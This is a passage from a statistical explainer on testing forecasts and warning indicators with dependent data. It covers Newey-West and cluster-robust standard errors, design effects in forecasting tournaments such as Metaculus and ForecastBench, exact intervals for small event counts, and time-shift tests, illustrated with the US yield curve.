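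Automatic bandwidths can be much worse. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), a paper on software for comparing forecasts, lists several rules for choosing them. One widely used rule sets M to 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded up, which is only 5 for 240 forecasts. This value depends on the length of the record, not the horizon, so it leaves out seven of the eleven lags at which overlap creates correlation. For the triangular pattern, this makes the standard error 40% too small. A more recent rule, 1.3√n, gives a bandwidth of 21 and a standard error about 10% too small. The wider bandwidth includes more estimated autocovariances, which reduces the bias but adds noise.

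### The block bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates a standard error by resampling the record. The ordinary version draws single months at random, which destroys the dependence between them. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive months, with replacement, and joins them until the artificial record is as long as the real one. Each month's forecast and outcome must stay together. The standard error is the standard deviation of the statistic across several thousand such records. The method is most useful for statistics with no convenient standard error formula, such as precision or the Brier skill score.

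Resampling preserves correlation within each block but not between blocks, so short blocks make the standard error too small. For an average, blocks of length M give almost the same standard error as Newey and West's formula with bandwidth M. In the example, the standard error is about 0.031 with blocks of six months, 0.039 with twelve and 0.043 with 24.

In theory, the best block length for estimating a variance grows with the cube root of the sample size. For 240 monthly forecasts the cube root is about 6, but six-month blocks would split every twelve-month run. With overlapping windows, a block should cover at least one full horizon and preferably several, but two-year blocks leave only ten to draw from, so the bootstrap mostly rearranges the same few episodes. If the analyst cuts the record into 20 one-year blocks, four of which contain the run-up to an event, about 1% of the artificial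 records contain no event, and their hit rate is undefined.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) cites simulations suggesting that the bootstrap is reliable only if the dependence is not too strong for the length of the record.

### Small-sample corrections and wider critical values

In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two changes to the Diebold–Mariano test. The first multiplies the statistic by

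√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n],

which roughly corrects for the tendency of estimated autocovariances to be too low. The second replaces the normal critical value with one from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 240 forecasts with a horizon of 12, the multiplier is 0.95 and the critical value rises only from 1.96 to 1.97. For 25 forecasts the multiplier is 0.54, which nearly halves the statistic.

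This correction is still common. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts with a standard economic model of inflation, uses it with h − 1 lags on 204 to 208 forecasts.

The t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom still assumes n independent pieces of information about the variance, and a dependent record has far fewer. When the estimate of ω² happens to be too low, DM is too large. The usual critical value of 1.96 ignores this risk because the theory behind it lets the bandwidth become a negligible fraction of a very long record, where the estimate is practically exact. Fixed-smoothing theory instead holds that fraction constant, so the noise in ω² remains part of the calculation. With b = M/n, the 5% critical value for Newey and West's weights is approximately

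1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³.

It is 2.22 for a bandwidth of 21 and 240 forecasts. The different methods give these results for the running example:

| Method | Standard error | DM | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months treated as independent | 0.014 | 3.88 | 1.96 |
| Newey–West, bandwidth 5 | 0.029 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Newey–West, bandwidth 12 | 0.039 | 1.37 | 1.96 |
| Newey–West, bandwidth 21, fixed smoothing | 0.043 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
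| Hansen–Hodrick, 11 lags | 0.047 | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| One reading a year | 0.049 | 1.09 | 2.09 |
| Hansen–Hodrick with the 1997 correction | 0.050 | 1.07 | 1.97 |

Only the first row shows a significant lead, although the result with the automatic bandwidth is close to significant. Even these results overstate the indicator's skill, because its 60% and 7% figures come from the same record used to score it.

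Shin and Schor give a real example in which the choice of test decides the result. For the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, they compared a forecast of no change with the estimates of current-quarter US output growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' forecasts. Three standard tests gave statistics of 2.79, 2.76 and 2.24, and all rejected equal accuracy. Four alternatives, three with fixed smoothing and one with block averages, did not. One alternative had a statistic of 2.26, higher than the 2.24 that led to a rejection, but its critical value was about 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the alternatives when the two kinds of test disagree.

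### How often the tests reject a true null

A 5% test should reject a true null 5% of the time. Shin and Schor checked this by simulating forecasters who were equally accurate by construction, with 5,000 artificial records for each setting. These are the rejection rates at a horizon of 12 steps, averaged over four strengths of dependence:

| Test | 25 forecasts | 75 forecasts | 175 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
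|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano, 11 lags | 34.8% | 16.0% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 13.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Newey–West, automatic bandwidth | 20.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| Newey–West, fixed smoothing | 8.2% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Averages of five blocks | 6.7% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 5.7% |

Seventy-five monthly forecasts span about six separate one-year windows, a common situation for warning indicators. With a sample this size, the original test rejects a true null three times as often as it should. It rejects nearly as often, 15.5% of the time, in a second set of simulations where the dependence stops at lag 11, as the test assumes.

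The larger critical values account for much of the improvement. At 75 forecasts, the test with the larger bandwidth and the usual critical value of 1.96 rejected the null between 9.9% and 11.8% of the time, depending on the horizon. Using fixed-smoothing critical values with the same statistic lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 5.2%.

For very short records, Harvey and colleagues got the best results from an estimator that measures the slowest cycles in the data. The estimate can't be negative, and the test based on it takes its critical values from a t-distribution with few degrees of freedom. At the 10% level, the test's rejection rate stayed below 12% except with eight forecasts and strong dependence.

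Coroneo and Iacone found that fixed-smoothing tests also reject a true null too often as the differences become more persistent. In their simulations, the outcome depends on a variable with autocorrelation φ, which one of the two forecasters ignores. With 50 forecasts and a bandwidth of √n, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null 5% of the time when φ was zero, 12% when it was 0.8, 23% when it was 0.9 and 71% when it was 0.99. With 100 forecasts, the last two rates were still 18% and 65%.

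Persistence also made real differences harder to detect. When one forecaster was better, the test on 50 forecasts detected it 82% of the time with φ at zero but 16% of the time with φ at 0.9. With φ at 0.9, the test rejected more often (23% of the time) when the forecasters were equally good, so a rejection gives the analyst little evidence about whether they differ.

Using real data, Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, the constant's average squared error was about ten times the model's, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy. The differences in squared error had an autocorrelation of 0.86 because the constant forecast stayed wrong for years at a time. A constant base rate is also the natural benchmark for a warning indicator, so the same problem is likely when evaluating one. Coroneo and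 Iacone suggest checking the differences for a unit root before running the test. A unit root is an extreme form of persistence in which a series doesn't return to a fixed average.

### Testing yes-or-no forecasts

An on-or-off indicator doesn't announce probabilities, so an analyst may prefer to test whether its signals and the outcomes are related. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann devised a popular test for this in 1992. It compares the share of correct forecasts with the share expected if the indicator and the outcome were unrelated. (They call the first share the hit rate, but it includes correct negatives and is what the first section called accuracy.)

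In the running example, 85% of forecasts are correct. An unrelated indicator that was on equally often would be correct in 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 65% of months. The test statistic for this gap is about 9, but the test assumes independent outcomes.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, showed that the statistic is nearly equivalent to the t-statistic from a simple regression:

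yₜ = α + βxₜ + uₜ.

Here yₜ is 1 if the event followed and 0 otherwise, and xₜ is 1 if the indicator was on and 0 otherwise. The slope β is the event's frequency when the indicator was on minus its frequency when the indicator was off. This form lets the analyst use corrected standard errors for β. In the example, β is 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53. The ordinary t-statistic is 10.9. A Newey–West standard error with a bandwidth of 21 reduces it to 2.6, which is still above the fixed-smoothing critical value of 2.22.

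The indicator passes this test but fails the Diebold–Mariano test because the two have different null hypotheses. If events followed 40% of alarm months, twice the base rate, the indicator would be informative. But 60% and 20% are equally far from 40%, so the two forecasters would have the same expected Brier score during alarms. To pass the Diebold–Mariano test, the indicator must be related to events and the first forecaster's probabilities must be accurate enough to beat the base rate.

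Pesaran and Timmermann's other correction adds the previous values of y and x to the regression, to test whether the indicator helps once the recent past is known. They tested it on unrelated simulated series with an autocorrelation of 0.8, converted to yes-or-no form. The 1992 test's rate of rejecting the true null rose from 15% with 20 observations to 23% with 50 and 25% with 1,000. With the lagged values added, the rate was between 4.6% and 6.8% at every sample size they tried.

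This correction suits outcomes that persist on their own, such as recessions, better than outcomes that persist because windows overlap. In the running example, the outcome differs from the previous month's in only eight months, when a window first includes an event or stops including it. Once the regression includes last month's outcome, it has little left to explain except those eight changes. A forecaster also wouldn't know last month's outcome yet, because it takes a year to settle.

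Pesaran and Timmermann applied their methods to professional forecasts of American growth from 1992 to 2005, sorting growth into two, three or four ranges. Forecasts for the current year looked strongly informative in the uncorrected tests. After correction, clear evidence remained only with four ranges. They found no ability to predict the right range a year ahead.

### Why the methods need many blocks

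All these methods estimate how much an average varies by comparing different parts of the record, so they need many nearly independent parts. In a short record, a test can have the correct rejection rate when the null is true and still rarely detect a real difference. In one set of Shin and Schor's simulations, one forecaster was truly better and the horizon was 12 steps. After they adjusted the tests to reject a true null exactly 5% of the time, the fixed-smoothing test detected the difference in 6.8% of records with 75 forecasts and 62.7% of records with 1,000 forecasts, which contain about 83 separate windows.

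Warning indicators are also harder to test because they are useful mainly around rare events. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, found that professional forecasters beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions. A test on the average of the whole record can miss such an advantage, so their test uses the largest average over short moving windows. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that changes in the expected difference also inflate the estimated long-run variance, which can weaken the Diebold–Mariano test. Looking at shorter periods helps locate an advantage but doesn't increase the number of recessions in the record.

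*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that, for forecasts of extreme values, every valid test has almost no power when the expected number of misses is small. Misses are outcomes outside a forecast range, and they are the informative observations for these forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test may still reject often, but its extra rejections are errors. In one simulation with 250 observations and ranges that should miss 1% of the time, the test favoured the narrower range in 12% of samples.

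Cluster-robust standard errors, which group forecasts by shared event instead of by date, also need many groups to be reliable. In the running example, without one of the three events the indicator caught, β would fall from 0.53 to 0.33 and its corrected t-statistic from 2.6 to 1.6, which is no longer significant.

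## When many questions are settled by the same event

Forecasting tournaments usually ask each question once, so overlapping windows cause them little trouble, but one event often settles many of their questions. Suppose a tournament asks whether AI models will reach a certain score on each of ten benchmarks by December. If a company releases a much better model in November, most of the answers will be "yes"; otherwise, most will be "no". A forecaster who correctly expected the release would get most of the ten questions right through that one guess.

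### The design effect

Questions that share an event or cause form a cluster. Suppose each cluster has m questions, each result has variance σ², and any two results in the same cluster have correlation r. The total for a cluster then has variance mσ² from the individual results and m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs:

Var(total) = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. The term comes from survey sampling, where people in the same village tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

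Suppose a forecaster has answered 50 questions, ten about each of five events, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the same event. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 50 questions provide as much information as about 13.5 independent ones (50/3.7). The standard error is about 1.9 times as large as the textbook formula for independent questions gives.

Asking more questions about the same events soon adds little to the effective sample size. Going from ten to 100 questions about each of the five events raises it only to 16.3, and it can never exceed 5/0.3, or 16.7. Keeping ten questions per event and adding a sixth event raises it to 16.2, so ten questions about a new event increase it nearly as much as 450 more about the old ones.

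Each twelve-month alarm in the running example is a cluster with a correlation of 1, so the design effect is 12 and the effective sample size is five, as before.

### How a lucky guess wins a contest

Paleka and colleagues model a shared event as a hidden fair coin that determines whether a series of other coins will land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. A calibrated forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, gives a 50% chance of heads for every flip. A gambler gives a two-thirds chance every time. Under a logarithmic score, where higher is better, the calibrated forecaster gets −0.69 per flip. The gambler averages −0.64 if the other coins are biased towards heads and −0.87 if they are biased towards tails. The gambler scores worse on average across the two cases, but beats the calibrated forecaster in about half of all long contests.

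The hidden coin gives any two flips a correlation of 1/9, so even thousands of flips provide no more information than nine independent ones. An analyst who treated 500 flips as independent would typically find a lucky gambler 3.9 standard errors ahead.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning, at some cost to the accuracy of individual answers. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. A gambler who has to guess four hidden coins will get them all right only once in 16 tries on average. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to change between periods, so that a particular election, for example, is still undecided in only one of them.

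### Cluster-robust standard errors

Using the design effect requires a value for r. Cluster-robust standard errors avoid this by measuring how far the results in each cluster err together. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from every result, adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares:

Var(mean) = (1/n²) × Σ (total deviation of cluster g)².

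Deviations within a cluster partly cancel if the results are independent but accumulate if they move together, which makes the square of their sum larger. The method allows any pattern of correlation within clusters but assumes that different clusters are independent.

With few clusters, the standard error is too small because each cluster pulls the overall mean towards itself, which shrinks the deviations. For G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or 80% with five clusters. The estimate is also noisy because it is computed from only one squared total per cluster. As with the long-run variance, this noise causes extra false rejections.

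The table gives the resulting error rates for tests that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. The clusters are equal in size and their averages follow a normal distribution, so the rates can be calculated exactly.

| Clusters | Rejections with the raw standard error and 1.96 | Rejections after multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) | Critical value that gives 5% after this correction |
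|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.2% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.6% | 2.01 |

The critical values in the last column come from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. They are less accurate when clusters differ greatly in size, because one or two large clusters can dominate the sum.

For such cases many economists use the wild cluster bootstrap, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller popularised in 2008. The analyst measures each result's deviation from the value implied by the null hypothesis. The computer then flips the signs of these deviations at random, flipping all those in a cluster together, and recalculates the t-statistic each time. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a t-statistic at least as large as the original.

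In the running example, precision is 60% and the null is the base rate of 20%, so the three successful alarms deviate from the null by 0.8 and the two false ones by −0.2. The corrected cluster-robust standard error is 24.5 points, which gives a t-statistic of 1.63, well below the 2.78 required with five clusters. Treating the months as independent gave a z-score of 7.7. Five clusters have 32 possible sign patterns, and eight of them give a t-statistic of at least 1.63 in either direction, so the bootstrap p-value is 0.25.

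With five clusters, the sign-flipping bootstrap can't produce a p-value below 2/32, or 6.3%, so it can never reject at the 5% level. It also assumes that deviations above and below the null value are equally likely, which is false for rare yes-or-no events. Exact methods for small counts suit this record better.

### What 4,101 football games are worth

The number of clusters isn't always a good guide to the effective sample size. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) studies models that estimate a team's chance of winning at each point in an American football game. Analysts train these models on individual plays, each labeled with the final result of its game. One large data set has 229,635 plays from only 4,101 games.

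Nobody knows the true chance of winning in a real game, so Brill and colleagues simulated a simplified sport. The ball starts in the middle of a short field and moves one step left or right at random on each play. When it reaches an end, one of the teams scores a point. After 56 plays the team with more points wins, and a coin flip settles ties. In this game the true chance of winning can be calculated exactly for every situation, so they could measure the error of a machine-learning model trained on simulated plays.

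The paper compares training the model on two kinds of data. In one, all 56 plays of a game shared its result. In the other, every play came from a different game, so the results were independent. Training on 4,101 whole games gave the same accuracy as training on about 128,000 independent plays (2,291 × 56). The paper's effective sample size of 2,291 therefore counts blocks of 56 independent plays, not games. Since 4,101 games contain about 230,000 plays, sharing results reduced the information by 44%.

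This loss is modest, given that every play in a game has the same result. If the model were estimating only how often the first team wins, the design effect would be 56 and the effective sample size would be 4,101 results. But it estimates a separate probability for each combination of time, score and field position, and each game's plays are spread over many combinations. Using all the plays gave much better estimates than using one play per game.

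The loss was also smaller with more data. The effective sample size was 31% of the nominal size for 2,050 games and 84% for 8,202, so no single design effect applies to both. A forecaster's average score is more like the first team's share of wins, and the number of separate events matters most for estimating it.

Even with thousands of clusters, the model's confidence intervals were too narrow. Brill and colleagues built intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time. The intervals did so 60% of the time when they resampled single plays, 71% when they resampled whole games, and 76% when they resampled games and then plays within each game. They attribute the shortfall to the bootstrap's reuse of old observations, which cannot show the full range of possible data. To reach 90%, they had to reduce the number of games drawn for each artificial data set to 35% of the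 original number. This made the intervals 6.3 percentage points wide on average, compared with 2.7 for resampling single plays. They could make this adjustment only because they knew the true probabilities.

### Correlated questions in forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and AI bots, proposed a system of question weights in 2024. Its example was a set of questions about which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. These questions contain less information than 15 independent ones, because the virus either spreads widely or stays contained, but more than a single question, because it may reach some countries and not others. In a group of N logically related questions, each question gets a weight of

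log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Three related questions get half a point each and count as 1.5 in total. Fifteen would count as 3.75.

If these totals equal the effective sample size, the formula implies a correlation of 0.89 for a pair of questions, 0.5 for a group of three and 0.21 for a group of fifteen. There is no obvious reason why correlation should fall this way as groups grow. Metaculus acknowledged that such weights are partly subjective, but argued that they are much better than treating every question as independent.

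The weighted t-test uses the sum of the weights instead of the number of questions in both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. The weights changed the rankings considerably on a provisional leaderboard, where one bot rose from 13th to 6th and another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

In its main comparison of bots and professionals in spring 2026, Metaculus gave all 99 questions a weight of 1, although it weighted some of the questions that only bots answered. The professional team led by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. This interval assumes that the 99 questions are independent. With a design effect of 2, it would run from about 6.4 points ahead to 3.9 behind. Metaculus drew these questions largely at random from a wide range of topics, which probably kept the clusters small.

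The same tournament compared eight AI models with versions of themselves that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version won all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 256 tries if the comparisons were independent. But all eight pairs answered the same questions, as Metaculus pointed out, so a few questions that happened to favour longer reasoning could have helped the longer-reasoning version in every pair.

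In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Allowing for positive correlation between questions could only make this lead less significant. It would also widen the range of true differences compatible with the data, so it does not support the claim that the two teams are equally good.

ForecastBench has larger clusters. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 of its questions. About half come from a single database of armed conflicts, and 509 ask whether a particular share or other security will rise in price. A market crash would settle most of those 509. The number of forecasts overstates the number of independent tests even more than the number of questions does. ForecastBench (2025) reports about 11,250 forecasts from each model for each set of questions, partly because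 the benchmark asks some questions for as many as eight future dates.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The bootstrap p-value for the best system was 0.41. The institute, which runs the benchmark, had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

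The human results in that comparison come from very few events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters made all their predictions on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their prediction-market questions had resolved, along with 521 questions built from data sets. AI systems had answered up to 3,076 market questions from 33 separate rounds, so one lucky or unlucky guess affects their results less.

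Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 market questions was 0.0173 better than the market prices' score, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval comes from resampling questions individually, which treats them as independent. If the questions came in groups of three, a correlation of about 0.1 within groups would widen the interval enough to reach zero.

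### Four AI questions from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, shows how shared events affect judgments about AI forecasting. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved. Four of them concerned AI performance on difficult tests, and the table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened.

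| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

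Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. Under that assumption, the results favour the experts by 65 to 1.

But all four questions depended heavily on how fast language models would improve, so the four surprises are closer to one large and important error than to four separate ones. If the outcomes always occurred together, the probability of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1.

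The other resolved questions fit this interpretation. Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50 in 2024. So their underestimate of AI progress wasn't part of a general tendency to expect too little from technology. Across all the short-term questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The 38 questions are also clustered, since they cover a handful of subjects, such as bioweapons, renewable energy and AI.

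### How much a related question adds

One reply is that the four AI questions could have resolved differently from one another, for example if models had mastered multiple-choice tests but failed to write Olympiad proofs. The forecasters clearly saw a difference, since the experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance and the Olympiad gold only 8.6%. The QuALITY forecast was hardly an error. A forecaster who had predicted which tests models would master first would deserve credit for getting the order right, which a single question could not have tested.

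The design effect measures this extra information. Four questions carry as much information as 2.1 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.3, 1.6 if it is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8.

An analyst with many events can estimate r from the scores. Suppose each event has m questions. Let B be m times the variance of the events' average scores and W the average variance of scores within an event. Then

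r = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W).

If 20 events have four questions each, and the variance of the scores is 0.02 between event averages and 0.03 within events, then B is 0.08 and r is 0.29. The 80 questions are then worth about 42 independent ones. To compare two forecasters, the analyst should again use the differences between their scores.

This method fails for the 2022 AI questions because they form only one cluster, and the spread between events can't be estimated from one event. Evaluators can instead ask forecasters, before the outcomes are known, how one result would change their forecast of another. Suppose a superforecaster gave 9.3% to the MATH result and 7.2% to the MMLU result, but would have raised the MMLU figure to 50% on learning that the MATH result had happened. The probability of both is then 0.093 × 0.5, or 4.65%, compared with 0.67% if they were independent. Dividing the difference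 by the product of the two outcomes' standard deviations, 0.290 and 0.258, gives a correlation of 0.53.

If every pair of questions had that correlation, the four would provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent questions. This estimate depends on the forecaster's own view of how closely the questions are linked, and someone who misjudged the pace of progress may also have misjudged those links.

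## What can be inferred from a handful of events

An analyst who can't estimate the correlation within a cluster can count each episode once instead. An episode is a stretch of time whose events share one cause, so four benchmark results that follow from the same advance count as one. The four events in the running example are years apart and count as four episodes. The indicator flagged three of them, and three of its five alarms were correct. With counts this small, the analyst can calculate the relevant probabilities exactly, without a standard error.

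### Exact and Bayesian intervals

If the indicator catches each event independently with probability p, the probability that it catches exactly k of n events is

C(n, k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from n. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, contains every value of p that is reasonably compatible with the count. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the p at which k or more catches would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the p at which k or fewer would. For three of four, the lower limit solves 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025 and the upper limit solves 1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so the interval runs from 19% to 99%.

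For a perfect record, the lower limit solves pᵏ = 0.025, which gives 0.025^(1/k). The upper limit is 100%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution for p, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. After k catches in n events, the distribution becomes a beta with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. (For a perfect record, analysts usually set the upper limit to 100%.)

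| Record | Exact 95% interval | Jeffreys 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 (hit rate in the running example) | 19% to 99% | 28% to 97% |
| 3 of 5 (precision in the running example) | 15% to 95% | 21% to 91% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% | 33% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | 56% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 78% to 100% |

The exact interval is wider because it must contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Suppose the true hit rate is 50% and there are four events. The exact interval then includes 50% for every possible count from zero to four, so it is right 100% of the time. The Jeffreys interval leaves out 50% after a count of zero or four, which happens one time in eight, so it is right only 87.5% of the time. Its coverage is closer to 95% when averaged over many possible hit rates, and *Interval Estimation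 for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends it as one of two options for small samples. With four events the choice hardly matters, since by either method the indicator might miss most events or almost none.

### What an alarm would catch by chance

A high hit rate may only mean that the alarm is on much of the time. If an alarm is on for a fraction q of the record and is unrelated to the events, it catches each event with probability q and all k of them with probability qᵏ. Such an alarm that is on half the time has a 25% chance of catching two of two events and a 0.4% chance of catching eight of eight.

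In the running example, q is 60/240, or 25%. The probability of catching at least three of the four events by chance is 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴, or 5.1%. Treating the months as independent gave a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion.

The right q depends on what counts as a catch. It is 25% if the indicator has to be on at a fixed time before the event, say six months ahead. If a single alarm month anywhere in the preceding year is enough, each twelve-month alarm can catch events in 23 months. Then q is 115/240, or 48%, and the chance of catching at least three of the four events rises to 28%. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar calculation from a study of whether floods lead to epidemics, in which the probability that an unrelated epidemic falls in the period after a given flood is the length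 of that period divided by the length of the record.

### Sliding the alarms against the events

These calculations assume that events fall at random times, but many events have a typical spacing. For example, a new recession can't begin until the last one ends. If alarms have a similar spacing, the two series can line up several times in a row after a single coincidence.

A time-shift test allows for overlapping hits and dependent events. The analyst moves the whole alarm series earlier or later by some number of months, counts the events it would have caught, and repeats this for every possible shift. The alarms and events keep their lengths and the gaps between them, so only the alignment of the two series changes. The p-value is the share of shifts, including a shift of zero, in which the alarms catch at least as many events as they did in the real alignment.

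Suppose the six blocks in the running example come in the order hit, false alarm, hit, false alarm, hit, missed event, and that months shifted past the end of the record wrap around to the beginning. With catches judged six months ahead, 36 of the 240 shifts catch three events, so the p-value is 15%. This is about three times the 5.1% from the simple calculation because the blocks are three years apart, so moving every alarm three or six years later still catches three events (the second, third and fourth).

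A permutation test shuffles the record instead of sliding it. Shuffling single months would destroy the dependence between them, much as shuffling earthquake times removed the aftershock sequences in Luen and Stark's test, so the test shuffles whole years to keep each alarm intact. With five alarm years and four events in 20 years, the alarms match at least three events in 3.2% of the arrangements. This is lower than the time-shift result because shuffling years still breaks up the three-year spacing.

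Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated on-off series that changed state slowly. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables, usually gave a false positive. The time-shift test, run at the 5% level, gave one in 10 of 1,000 simulations, and it detected a real link in 869 of 1,000 simulations that had one. Harris proved that the test doesn't give false positives too often as long as one of the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Liang and colleagues proved similar guarantees for tests that astronomers use to decide whether two gravitational-wave detectors have picked up the same signal.

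The number of shifts limits how small the p-value can be. Harris's version shifts one series by up to N steps in each direction, without joining the end of the record to the beginning. If m of the shifts, again including zero, do at least as well as the real alignment, the p-value is m/(N + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(N + 1), so reaching 5% takes at least 19 steps each way.

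A slow indicator needs many more shifts. In the running example, the alarms can slide by a few months and still catch all three events, which happens at twelve neighbouring shifts. Even if no other shift did as well, the wrap-around test couldn't give a p-value below 12/240, or 5%. Harris's version would have to shift the series by 239 months in each direction to reach 5%, which requires a record of more than 40 years.

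### Dropping one episode at a time

Repeating the calculation with each episode removed in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them. In the running example, a single episode determines whether the result looks significant. Dropping one of the caught events, along with the year before it, leaves a record of two out of three and raises the probability of doing that well by chance from 5% to 11%. Dropping the missed event leaves three out of three and lowers the probability to 2%.

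If a rule has caught every event, dropping one event and recounting the hits is uninformative, because eight out of eight always becomes seven out of seven. The analyst should also choose the threshold and any other settings again without the dropped event, then check whether the refitted rule would have caught it.

### How long a convincing record takes

Beating chance is a low standard for an indicator that someone plans to rely on. It may be more useful to test whether the indicator catches more than half of all events. A perfect record must cover at least five events to reject a 50% hit rate at the one-sided 5% level, because an indicator with that hit rate would catch four of four events 6.3% of the time and five of five 3.1% of the time. Catching four of five is not enough, since the same indicator would do at least that well 19% of the time.

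Good indicators also miss events. One with a true hit rate of 90% has only a 59% chance of catching five out of five. The test still allows no misses with six or seven events, so waiting for them lowers the chance of passing, to 48% at seven. With eight events the test allows one miss, and the chance rises to 81%. If the true hit rate is 80%, the chance of passing first exceeds 80% at 18 events, of which the indicator must catch at least 13.

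The table converts these counts into average waiting times. The rate for American recessions is based on dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). From 1945 to 2020, recessions began an average of 75 months apart.

| Average gap between events | Years for 5 events | Years for 8 events | Years for 18 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 years | 10 | 16 | 36 |
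| 5 years (running example) | 25 | 40 | 90 |
| 6.25 years (US recessions) | 31 | 50 | 113 |
| 20 years | 100 | 160 | 360 |

Actual waits vary widely. If events come at random with an average gap of five years, the wait for the fifth is between 10 and 46 years in 90% of cases.

### The US yield curve

The best-known short track record is that of the yield curve, which compares interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Long-term bonds normally pay more than short-term ones. When long-term bonds pay less, the curve is inverted, and many economists treat this as a warning of recession.

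The number of recessions the yield curve is credited with predicting depends on the rule and the starting date. The San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018) used the gap between ten-year and one-year rates and allowed two years for a recession to begin. By that rule, the curve had signalled all nine recessions since 1955, with one false positive in the mid-1960s. Campbell Harvey, the economist who originated the indicator, counted eight out of eight since the 1960s with no false positives, according to Fortune (2024). The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* also credits inversions with predicting the last eight recessions, but it counts three false positives: an inversion in late 1966, a very flat curve in late 1998, and an inversion from late 2022 to late 2024.

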